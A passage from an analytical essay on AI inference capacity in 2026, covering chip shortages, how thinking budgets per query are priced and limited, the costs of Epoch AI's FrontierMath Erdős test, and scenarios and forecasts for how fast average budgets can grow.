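The objections also matter more for investors than for chip supply. Search summaries that nobody asked for still use chips, and so do tokens sold at a loss, though a provider could drop both quickly if it needed the chips for something else. The objection about rereading is stronger. Agents reread a lot of cached text, which needs much less computing than new text, so a token count dominated by agents overstates the load on the chips.

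Matsuoka also argues that companies became more careful about AI spending in the second quarter of 2026. Many had encouraged staff to use as many tokens as possible, then found that they had spent a year's AI budget within months. In one survey, about 60% of companies said they were limiting their spending. However, SemiAnalysis (2026), which interviewed large companies about this, estimates that the top tenth of customers bring in most of the revenue and are very unlikely to cut back in 2026.

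Matsuoka wanted two quarters of new data before deciding, and the first supports SemiAnalysis. Rents rose, Azure's growth sped up, and OpenRouter's traffic jumped again in October. Underlying growth could still be within Matsuoka's range of two- to threefold. Microsoft's AI revenue grew 2.2-fold in the year to spring, but a company that has sold all its capacity can't grow faster than it adds machines, so its revenue understates how fast demand is rising. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April, though some of that growth came at competitors' expense.

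The two accounts predict different things for the next year or so.

| What to watch | If demand is outrunning supply | If demand is overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Rents on older chips as Nvidia's Rubin arrives | Stay high | Fall |
| Usage limits | Loosen only when a provider gets more chips | Loosen without new chips |
| Tokens per completed task | Fall, but total use keeps growing quickly | Fall, and total use levels off |
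| Spending on AI | Keeps up with the load on chips | Falls behind it |

Tokens and dollars per task would be the best evidence, but outsiders don't yet have a reliable series, as Zhu's withdrawn estimate showed. The rents and usage limits so far fit the first account. They show that chips were short in 2026 and that the shortage had not eased by November, but they can't show that demand is growing tenfold. Recent token counts suggest slower growth.

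### Shorter thinking, higher prices or fewer users

How a shortage affects users depends mostly on how they pay. A subscriber pays the same however long the model thinks, so the provider has to limit the thinking. Anthropic lowered the default thinking setting in Claude Code several weeks before it tightened the peak-hour limits, though it may have had other reasons. It also made Sonnet, a smaller model, the default for some users, and ChatGPT's automatic mode gives easy questions to a model that answers immediately. These changes shorten the average thinking time per query.

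Quotas shorten thinking time indirectly, because longer thinking leaves room for fewer questions. With a hypothetical allowance of 10 million tokens a week, a subscriber can ask 1,000 questions with 10,000 tokens of thinking each or 100 questions with 100,000 each. Customers who pay by the token can buy as much thinking as they like, so a shortage would mean higher prices or a smaller choice of models for them.

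User numbers show little sign of falling. Four million developers a week were using Codex in the spring, and the number was rising quickly. Some of Anthropic's business customers left because of the outages, but the one the Wall Street Journal named, the software company Retool, switched to OpenAI.

Everyone may also have to wait longer. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) examined real traffic at Microsoft during a peak hour. When the system assigned requests to machines in simple rotation, half of the requests waited at least 5.9 times as long for their first token as they would have without competing requests. Short requests were stuck behind long ones. In another test, they sent short, medium and long inputs to separate groups of machines and needed only about half as many GPUs for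 the same work. Some of the shortage therefore comes from how providers allocate the chips they already have.

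## Can a single query think much longer than the average one?

A chip shortage holds down the average thinking budget, but one query can still get thousands of times the average as long as few others do. Epoch AI tried budgets of this size in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026), which gave five models 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An attempt ended when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours, whichever came first.

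Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of them. It solved two, for $218 and $247. At $300 an attempt, a success rate of 3% implies a cost of about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again with larger budgets, and spent over $220,000 across all attempts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. An ordinary request with 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens therefore costs 10 cents, and a $300 attempt costs as much as 3,000 ordinary requests. That is still very little compared with total spending on generative AI. Exponential View estimates that customers spent $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or more than $220,000 a minute. One percent of that spending would pay for 11,000 attempts a day, enough to repeat the whole test 160 times.

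### Why more chips don't shorten the wait

Time is a tighter limit. At 35 tokens per second, a million tokens take eight hours and 100 million take 33 days. More chips can't shorten this, because each token depends on the ones before it.

The Erdős attempts were slow in the same way. Astra's successful attempts typically cost about $15 an hour. At that rate, $300 lasts about 20 hours, and an attempt with a budget above $1,100 would have reached the 72-hour limit before spending it all. Spending $10,000 on one attempt would take four weeks. A single agent would have needed 20 months to spend the whole $220,000, but Epoch AI drew up the test in August and published the results on 1 September, so it must have run many attempts at once.

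The speed of a chain depends on how long the chips take for each pass of the model:

$$t = t_0 + \frac{W + Bc}{M}$$

*W* is the size of the model's weights, *B* the number of users sharing the chips, *c* the size of each user's cache, *M* the memory bandwidth, and *t*₀ a fixed delay for communication and scheduling. For Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, Epoch AI's corrected figures give a delay of 5 ms and an effective bandwidth of about 173 TB per second. The table applies these figures to users who each have 100,000 tokens of context.

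| Users on the rack | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 35,500 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 126 | 126 |

Cutting the number of users from 1,000 to 100 makes each chain almost three times as fast but reduces the rack's output by more than 70%. Going from 100 users to one adds only 25% more speed and reduces the remaining output by 99%. The chips can skip many of the weights when they serve one user, but the 5 ms delay alone would keep the speed below 200 tokens per second. Speculative decoding could raise these speeds up to threefold.

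Long contexts slow a chain mainly because of other users' caches. One user's million-token cache adds only 0.2 ms to each pass, but the caches of several hundred such users take up most of each pass's time.

### Faster chips

Cerebras, an American chip company, avoids the memory bottleneck by leaving a silicon wafer whole instead of cutting it into chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) explains that each wafer-sized chip has 44 GB of memory, called SRAM, on the same silicon as its arithmetic units, so the weights never have to leave the chip. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up far more space per gigabyte and costs more, according to *Cerebras*, a newsletter article from February 2026.

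Cerebras's newest rack, the CS-4, has 225 times the memory bandwidth of a GB200 rack but about a hundredth of the memory, based on its published specifications (Cerebras, 2026). Kimi K2.6's weights alone would need four of these racks, not counting the memory for users' caches.

The speeds available in 2026 vary widely. Artificial Analysis measured 54 tokens per second for Astra at its highest reasoning effort. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median of 84 for Astra's fast mode, which costs twice as much. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second. Lagonsin's *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (2026) reports a plan to reach 3,000 by combining Cerebras chips with GPUs.

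| Service | Tokens per second | One million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rough minimum | 35 | 8 hours | 33 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 54 | 5 hours | 21 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | 84 | 3 hours | 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | 750 | 22 minutes | 37 hours |
| Gimlet and Cerebras, target | 3,000 | 6 minutes | 9 hours |

Agents gain less than these speeds suggest. In Cerebras's own test on office tasks, Ultrafast finished only 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, although OpenAI says it writes up to 14 times as fast. If it did write 14 times as fast in the test, everything else, such as running tools and reading files, must have taken about 12% of the standard service's time, so even instant writing would make the job less than nine times as fast.

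Fast chips are also scarce. OpenAI launched Ultrafast for a small group of customers in August and promised to expand access as capacity grew. It has agreed to deploy 750 MW of Cerebras computing by 2028, compared with the 1.9 GW of data centers it was using at the end of 2025.

### Reading a very long context

An agent that works for days also has to keep track of what it has done. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured how long four models took to produce their first token after receiving prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, with reasoning turned off. It fitted a curve to the waiting time:

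$$\text{wait} = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^2$$

Here *x* is the length of the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had a clear squared term, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was close to a straight line. Claude Opus 5 looked similar to Sonnet, but its measurements were too noisy to be sure. The table gives the extra wait for another 10,000 tokens. The last column is an extrapolation far beyond the tested range.

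| Model | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million | At 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.14 s | 0.32 s | 2.2 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |

Epoch AI attributes the difference to the models' design. The squared term comes from full attention, which relates every token to all earlier ones. Some newer models use full attention in only a quarter of their layers, or replace it with kinds of attention that take less compute.

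Up to a million tokens, this hardly affects thinking time. At that length, Sol needs a third of a second to read another 10,000 tokens, but three minutes to write 10,000 at 54 per second. At ten million tokens, the squared term would start to cause noticeable delays. On the fitted curves, Sol would take about 19 minutes to read the whole prompt and Sonnet about two, and an agent that lost its cache would have to wait that long again. OpenAI's coding agent avoids very long contexts by condensing its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens. OpenAI has also been improving its models, and the squared term is 59% smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol.

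### Running attempts side by side

A hundred attempts of a million tokens each use the same 100 million tokens as the 33-day chain, but they finish in eight hours if they run at the same time. Running several attempts at once shortens the wait even when every attempt succeeds. Astra solved Erdős problem 74 in all six of its attempts, which took between 5 and 19 hours. If Epoch AI had started all six together and stopped when the first one finished, it would have had a proof after 5 hours instead of an average of 11, but it would have paid roughly $430 instead of $159.

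The larger benefit comes on problems that a model solves only sometimes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. If the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds is one third, at least one of three attempts will succeed 70% of the time, and at least one of ten will succeed 98% of the time.

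Someone still has to find the one good answer among the bad ones. Lean can check proofs automatically, but writing a proof in Lean can be a large job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalized before. Business plans have no such checker, so a person would have to read every version. A provider can instead choose the most common answer, but if the model gives the same wrong answer half the time and the right one 30% of the time, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

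Returns also diminish quickly once the easier problems are solved. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the problems that Astra never solved. If those attempts had succeeded 2% of the time on average, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only about 3%. The official run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems. Solving three more took the other $200,000, or about $67,000 each, though some of that money went to solving the same problems again.

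The official run also tested a larger budget by accident. Its software calculated Astra's spending at a cheaper model's prices, so the failed attempts actually used $545 to $572 each. With the extra money, Astra solved one more problem, problem 1, for $405, but Epoch AI left that solution out of the score.

These failures don't prove the remaining problems were out of reach. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. It is hard to tell how much of that progress came from a better model and how much from more thinking.

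Published successes can make long thinking look cheaper than it is. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens for ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. Adamczewski and Bloom's $10,000 figure includes failed attempts. The two sets of problems differ, but Adamczewski and Bloom's complaint that companies rarely disclose their failures applies to OpenAI's estimate.

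### Depth or number

Every long attempt uses chips that could have answered other queries. A developer that has just trained a model can run it on the same chips. In his essay for Forethought, Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that these chips are enough to run millions of copies. If each task used 100 times as much inference, the developer could run only 1% as many copies at once, or 20,000 instead of two million.

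Ord thinks this would soften the impact of a powerful new model. The first systems to match people at a job might even cost more than human wages for a while, so researchers could study them before the systems were widely used.

The word "copies" fits parallel attempts best, because 100 attempts at a task running side by side take up 100 places on the chips. A single chain 100 times as long takes up one place for 100 times as long, so many copies can still run at once, but each finishes only 1% as many tasks a day. In both cases, the total number of tasks completed falls at least a hundredfold.

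A developer can give some tasks much more inference than others, though. Ord considers giving a few important tasks 100,000 times the usual amount. If one query in 100 million got that much, total inference use would rise by only 0.1%. He doubts that a model of GPT-4's generation would keep improving through most of that extra inference.

### Who gets the long thinking

Providers leave much of the choice to customers by charging different prices for different speeds. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens. Customers who can wait two hours pay 30% less, and those who can wait eight hours pay 40% less. Ultrafast costs three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that, when a million output tokens will cost from $24 to $240 depending on speed. The discounts suit long thinking that nobody needs urgently, and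 they presumably help OpenAI fill its chips outside peak hours.

Users can also choose how hard the model thinks. Astra has five effort settings, from low to max. Artificial Analysis found that the low setting cost 82 cents per task on its tests and that costs varied up to fourfold between settings. That range is tiny compared with the thousands of ordinary requests in one Erdős attempt, so the longest thinking mostly comes from agents that keep working through many responses. (A single response from Astra can't exceed 128,000 tokens.)

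Ord points out that selling long thinking ends a period in which everyone could get the same quality of AI for about a dollar a day. By early 2025 OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to its heaviest use of inference. Epoch AI argues that even if a shortage leaves everyday users with smaller models, those models will soon be as good as today's best.

Other systems, such as ChatGPT's automatic mode, decide for the user according to how hard the question is. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *ATEST*, add the current load on the chip to that decision. Their system generates one answer, then up to eight in stages, and takes the most common. After each stage it estimates how much the next one would improve the chance that the leading answer stays ahead, and how much energy the next stage would use. It continues only if

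$$\frac{\text{expected gain in stability}}{\text{predicted energy}} \ge \gamma$$

where *γ* is a minimum gain per joule. If the first three answers are 42, 42 and 40, a fourth could matter, so the system may generate it on an idle chip but return 42 on a busy one. Load makes a large difference to the cost. Four attempts at a school mathematics problem used 122 joules on an idle chip and 456 joules when other jobs were competing for it.

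Under heavy load, ATEST answered every question on that test and got 60% right. A version that planned its budget in advance refused 42% of the questions to save energy and got 44% right overall. ATEST is a research prototype that Kashaniyan and Jannesari tested with small models on single chips. Generating answers in stages also makes some users wait longer. A large provider would face a different pattern of costs, but it could use the same rule to shorten thinking at busy times without setting a fixed quota.

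### When one expensive answer is worth it

Even if the average budget is small, customers can spend far more on a few important queries. For $10,000, a customer can buy 100,000 ordinary answers at 10 cents each or, at Astra's success rate, expect one solution to an open mathematical problem. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that this is a modest price for an important result. If the answer to a drug company's or chip designer's question is worth millions, even a small chance of success justifies a budget far too large for everyday use.

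The argument is strongest when the value of an answer rises in jumps rather than gradually. A proof that is 90% complete doesn't settle a conjecture, so the last stretch of thinking can be worth more than everything before it. A slightly better email, by contrast, isn't worth a thousand times the price. The argument is also stronger when we know which questions will benefit from long thinking, but so far nobody can predict that well. The official Erdős run cost roughly $20,000, and only $465 of that went into the two attempts that counted as successes. A reliable way to recognize hopeless attempts early would let the same chips support many more long ones.

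## How fast can thinking budgets grow from here?

A customer with an important question can keep buying longer attempts as long as the price and the wait are acceptable. The average budget depends on how quickly the chips that serve users gain capacity, and on how many more queries they have to answer. These effects combine easily if each is a yearly growth factor, where 1 means no change and 2 means doubling:

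$$\text{growth of the average budget} = \frac{H \times S \times E}{Q \times M}$$

| Factor | What grows | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | Tokens that all the chips could produce with the same model and type of request | 2.5 to 4.6, depending on the measure |
| *S* | Share of the chips that answers queries | about 2 at OpenAI from 2024 to 2025 |
| *E* | Useful thinking per unit of chip time, through better models and software | about 3, with a range of 1.4 to 8 |
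| *Q* | Number of queries | uncertain, perhaps 2 to 6 |
| *M* | Chip time per token, as users move to larger models | uncertain, perhaps 1 to 2 |

The efficiency factor counts only the threefold yearly gain from better models and software, not the whole fall in prices that *The Price of Progress* measured. Some of that gain comes from models that need fewer tokens. If a new model needs 1,000 tokens for a result that used to take 3,000, its chain of thought is shorter, but the user gets the same result for less money. The calculation therefore measures budgets in tokens of the starting year's quality.

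The share of chips for users can't keep growing. At OpenAI it can at most double once more, and it may well fall. AI 2027 expected the leading laboratory to use 28% of its computing for customers in 2026 but only 13% by the end of 2027, as research experiments took over. In that forecast the laboratory's total computing power nearly quadruples, while the part that serves customers grows only about 1.7-fold. (It also put the customers' share for 2025 at 30%, well below OpenAI's estimated half.)

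### Hardware alone

If only hardware capacity changes, a *k*-fold rise in the average budget takes ln *k* / ln *H* years.

| Hardware growth per year | 10-fold rise | 100-fold rise | 1,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 6.8 years | 13.7 years | 20.5 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 3.4-fold | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 4.6-fold | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |

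The lowest rate is roughly the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. The second is the growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, the third is Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of growth in token production, and the fourth is the growth in capacity for agents in the year to mid-2026. That year included the large step from Hopper to Blackwell chips, so four more years like it are unlikely.

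OpenAI announced o1 and, 99 days later, presented o3's thousandfold increase over it. In that time, capacity that grows 2.5-fold a year rises by 28%, and capacity that grows 4.6-fold a year rises by about half.

The table assumes that longer thinking means more attempts of the same length. If it instead means a single chain so long that the chips spend most of their time reading its cache, chip time rises with the square of the chain's length, and every figure in the table doubles. A chain 1,000 times as long would need a million times the capacity, which would take 15 years to reach if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. Sparse attention would shorten that time.

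### Three scenarios

The rates below are assumptions that stay close to the evidence in earlier sections. Each scenario holds its rates constant, which favors the first scenario.

| | Slow growth in use | Moderate growth in use | Rapid growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware capacity (*H*) | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Share for queries (*S*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency (*E*) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Queries (*Q*) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
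| Larger models (*M*) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Average budget, per year** | **4.5-fold** | **1.7-fold** | **0.83-fold** |
| Time to a 10-fold rise | 1.5 years | 4.5 years | never |
| Time to a 1,000-fold rise | 4.6 years | 13.5 years | never |

Even if use grows slowly, the average budget would take more than four years to grow as much as OpenAI's largest budget did in three months. Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fairer comparison. It took about four months and multiplied token use 20- to 60-fold for people who turned on extended thinking. The same increase for the average query would take two to three years in the first scenario and six to eight in the second.

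In the third scenario, queries grow faster than the capacity to serve them, so the average budget shrinks by 17% a year. If the laboratories in this scenario also raised research's share of their chips from 50% to 60% in one year, *S* would be 0.8 and the average budget would fall by a third that year. With research's share unchanged, the average budget would stay constant if queries grew fivefold a year (2.5 × 3 / 1.5).

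The number of queries can grow much faster than the number of users if each request from an agent counts as a query, since an agent may send 50 or 100 requests to finish one job. This makes a sixfold increase in queries more plausible, even though the number of people using AI can't grow that fast for long. The budget per request would then shrink while the thinking behind each finished job grew. For someone who only asks a chatbot questions, the third scenario means shorter thinking.

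The efficiency gain, *E*, matters more than any other assumption in the table, and its range is so wide that nobody can forecast the average budget with confidence. In the second scenario, the average budget falls by 22% a year if *E* is 1.4, the low end of its range, and grows 4.4-fold a year if *E* is 8.

The factors also affect one another. Better software makes tokens cheaper, which attracts more queries, so a high *E* probably leads to a high *Q*.

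### Why growth from a low base slows down

In May 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI examined a similar burst of growth in the computing used for reasoning training (the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models). OpenAI had used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. He argued that tenfold jumps every few months were possible only because reasoning training was still a small part of all training computing. Once it reached the scale of a leading developer's total training computing, it could grow only as fast as that total, about fourfold a year.

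Evidence of how little computation reasoning training used came mostly from outside OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ operations, worth around $1 million, to train R1 to reason, or about 20% of the computation used to pre-train the underlying model. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia and Microsoft used far less than DeepSeek for their own reasoning models, but those models first learned from examples written by other reasoning models, so they are weak evidence of how much computation it takes to advance the frontier. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wrote in January 2025 that every company's spending on this stage was small, and that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

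If o3 used about as much compute for reasoning training as R1, the largest training runs used about 170 times more. With reasoning compute growing tenfold every four months and total training compute growing fourfold a year, reasoning training would close that gap in 11 months. Starting from a level ten times lower would have added only five months, so at this growth rate the starting point hardly affects when growth has to slow down.

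The fast phase can't have lasted until late 2026. Eighteen months at that pace would have taken reasoning training from R1's level to about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. That is nearly 40 times the total for the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Epoch AI. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, 2026), and at that rate a 40-fold increase takes more than two years.

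It is less clear what ended the fast phase, because leading developers rarely reveal how much of their training goes to reasoning. They may have reached the limit set by total computing power, or run short of suitable problems first. The 2025 analysis allowed for both possibilities. It also noted that models could keep improving quickly after growth in computing power slowed, if better data and methods had caused much of the progress.

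Thinking budgets also started from a low base. Suppose long thinking uses 1% of the capacity that serves users, and its use grows tenfold every four months while capacity grows 2.5-fold a year. It would fill all of that capacity in nine months, or in 14 months if it started at 0.1%. After that, it could grow only as fast as hardware and efficiency allow.

But a training run has no equivalent of *Q*. When a provider doubles its serving capacity, the number of queries may double too, leaving the average thinking budget unchanged, whereas doubling a training budget doubles the training. Training can also grow for a while by taking over a laboratory's other chips. The average thinking budget has less room to grow this way, so its growth should slow sooner and more sharply than growth in reasoning training did.

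The analogy fails in the other direction for the largest thinking budgets, because a few very long queries never come close to using all of the world's AI chips.

### The AI 2027 forecast against the measured stock

The hardware factor depends on forecasts of the stock of chips. AI 2027 forecasts that the world's stock will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Its figures have so far been fairly close to Epoch AI's estimates of chips sold.

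| Date | AI 2027 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| End of 2024 | 8.5 million | just under 7 million |
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Mid-2026 | about 27 million (interpolated) | about 31 million |
| End of 2026 | 40 million | |
| End of 2027 | 100 million | |

The close match in 2025 is partly luck, because the forecast started too high and then grew too slowly. It was nearly right about Nvidia's sales in 2023, at 1.2 million H100e compared with about 1.1 million in Epoch AI's quarterly data. But it assumed that other companies, mostly Google, added another 800,000, and the estimates for Google's TPUs that year come to only about 190,000. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, the forecast stock grew 4.5-fold and the measured stock about 12-fold. (Epoch AI's series leaves out some early chips, so the true stock at the end of 2023 was somewhat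 larger than 1.6 million, and the true growth somewhat slower.)

To reach the forecast of 100 million H100e by December 2027, the stock now has to grow only 2.2-fold a year. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, about 120 million H100e will have been sold by then. Allowing three months for installation, just under 100 million would be running.

Spending is further ahead of AI 2027's forecast than the stock of chips is. AI 2027 forecast $600 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion before the end of the year. The stock of chips was only about two months ahead of the forecast in mid-2026. The two spending figures may not cover quite the same things, but rising prices for memory and other parts would produce a gap in this direction.

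The forecast was weakest on wafers. It predicted that they were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028, but TSMC called its own wafers the main bottleneck in January 2026. The forecast also predicted that wafer supply would slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, annual production of computing power would grow only 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, hardware alone would take more than four years to raise the average thinking budget tenfold.

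### What happens when spending stops rising

In the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov reaches a lower long-run rate based on spending. He compares the systems that train the largest models. GPT-4 trained in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power, which means growth of about 3.55-fold a year.

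Most of this growth came from higher spending. The cost of the largest training system rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar improved about 1.4-fold a year. If costs kept rising at that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. In 2030 it would cost $770 billion, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculates that the computing power of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028 and then take another 22 years to grow that much again.

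The figure of 1.4-fold a year may be slightly too low. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. At 1.49-fold a year, a 2,000-fold rise takes 19 years instead of 22.

According to a reply to the post, if the total chip area produced grows 1.3-fold a year and each unit of area gets 1.2 times as fast, computing power grows 1.56-fold a year even without rising investment. The reply suggests that chip designers would accept lower profits if their customers stopped spending more. Nesov answers that avoidable margins are at most about 60% of a system's cost, so giving them up would save less than three of the 22 years. Lower margins would raise thinking budgets only if factories could make the additional chips, which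 they couldn't in 2026.

Nesov's post is about training systems. The total computing power of the chips that serve users would slow its growth more gradually, because new chips add to those already installed, while a new training system largely replaces the last one. Suppose this total has been growing 2.5-fold a year when spending stops rising, and each dollar then buys 49% more computing power every year. The total still grows by 89% in the first year, 70% in the second and 62% in the third. Its growth approaches Nesov's rate of 49% only after many years, or sooner if owners start to retire large numbers of old chips.

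### What would make growth faster

Continued investment would do the most to expand thinking budgets, and so far it has continued. OpenAI internally forecast a data-center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, compared with 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so Nesov's condition of commercial success looks easier to meet than it did a year earlier. Gigawatt data centers take about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction.

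However, the cloud companies are running out of their own money to invest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would need to borrow, issue shares or draw on savings to expand further. AI investment is already running at $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output. If it kept growing by 70% a year, as it recently did at the largest cloud companies, it would be close to $5 trillion in 2029. That is possible only if AI is earning enough by then to justify it. Otherwise, Nesov's date for the slowdown would be about right.

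Chips designed for inference could raise *H* without more arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures on capacity for agents show that better memory has already done this to some extent. AI 2027 expected a much larger improvement by 2027, when the leading laboratory would have a $600,000 chip with 100 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 200 times its memory bandwidth. Bandwidth equal to one H100's would cost $3,000 on this chip, compared with $40,000 on the H100.

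That chip was a guess about what a laboratory might build. It would have 17.8 TB of HBM, about as much as 200 H100s, and factories already can't make enough HBM for today's chips, so they couldn't supply many of these. Cerebras's chips avoid HBM, but they would speed up single chains more than they would raise the average budget. AI 2027 lists Cerebras's WSE-3 at $2–3 million, with 5,800 times the H100's bandwidth but about half its memory.

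AI systems might also help design better chips. The evidence for a large effect is thin, and AI 2027 forecasts only a small one, even though AI systems surpass human researchers during 2027 in its scenario. It estimates that the average chip made that year would have 2.4 times the H100's performance for the same area of silicon, compared with 2.2 times on the ordinary trend, a gain of 9% that comes mostly from inference chips. Even in that scenario, hardware invented in the second half of 2027 comes into wide use only in 2028, because factories still have to make it.
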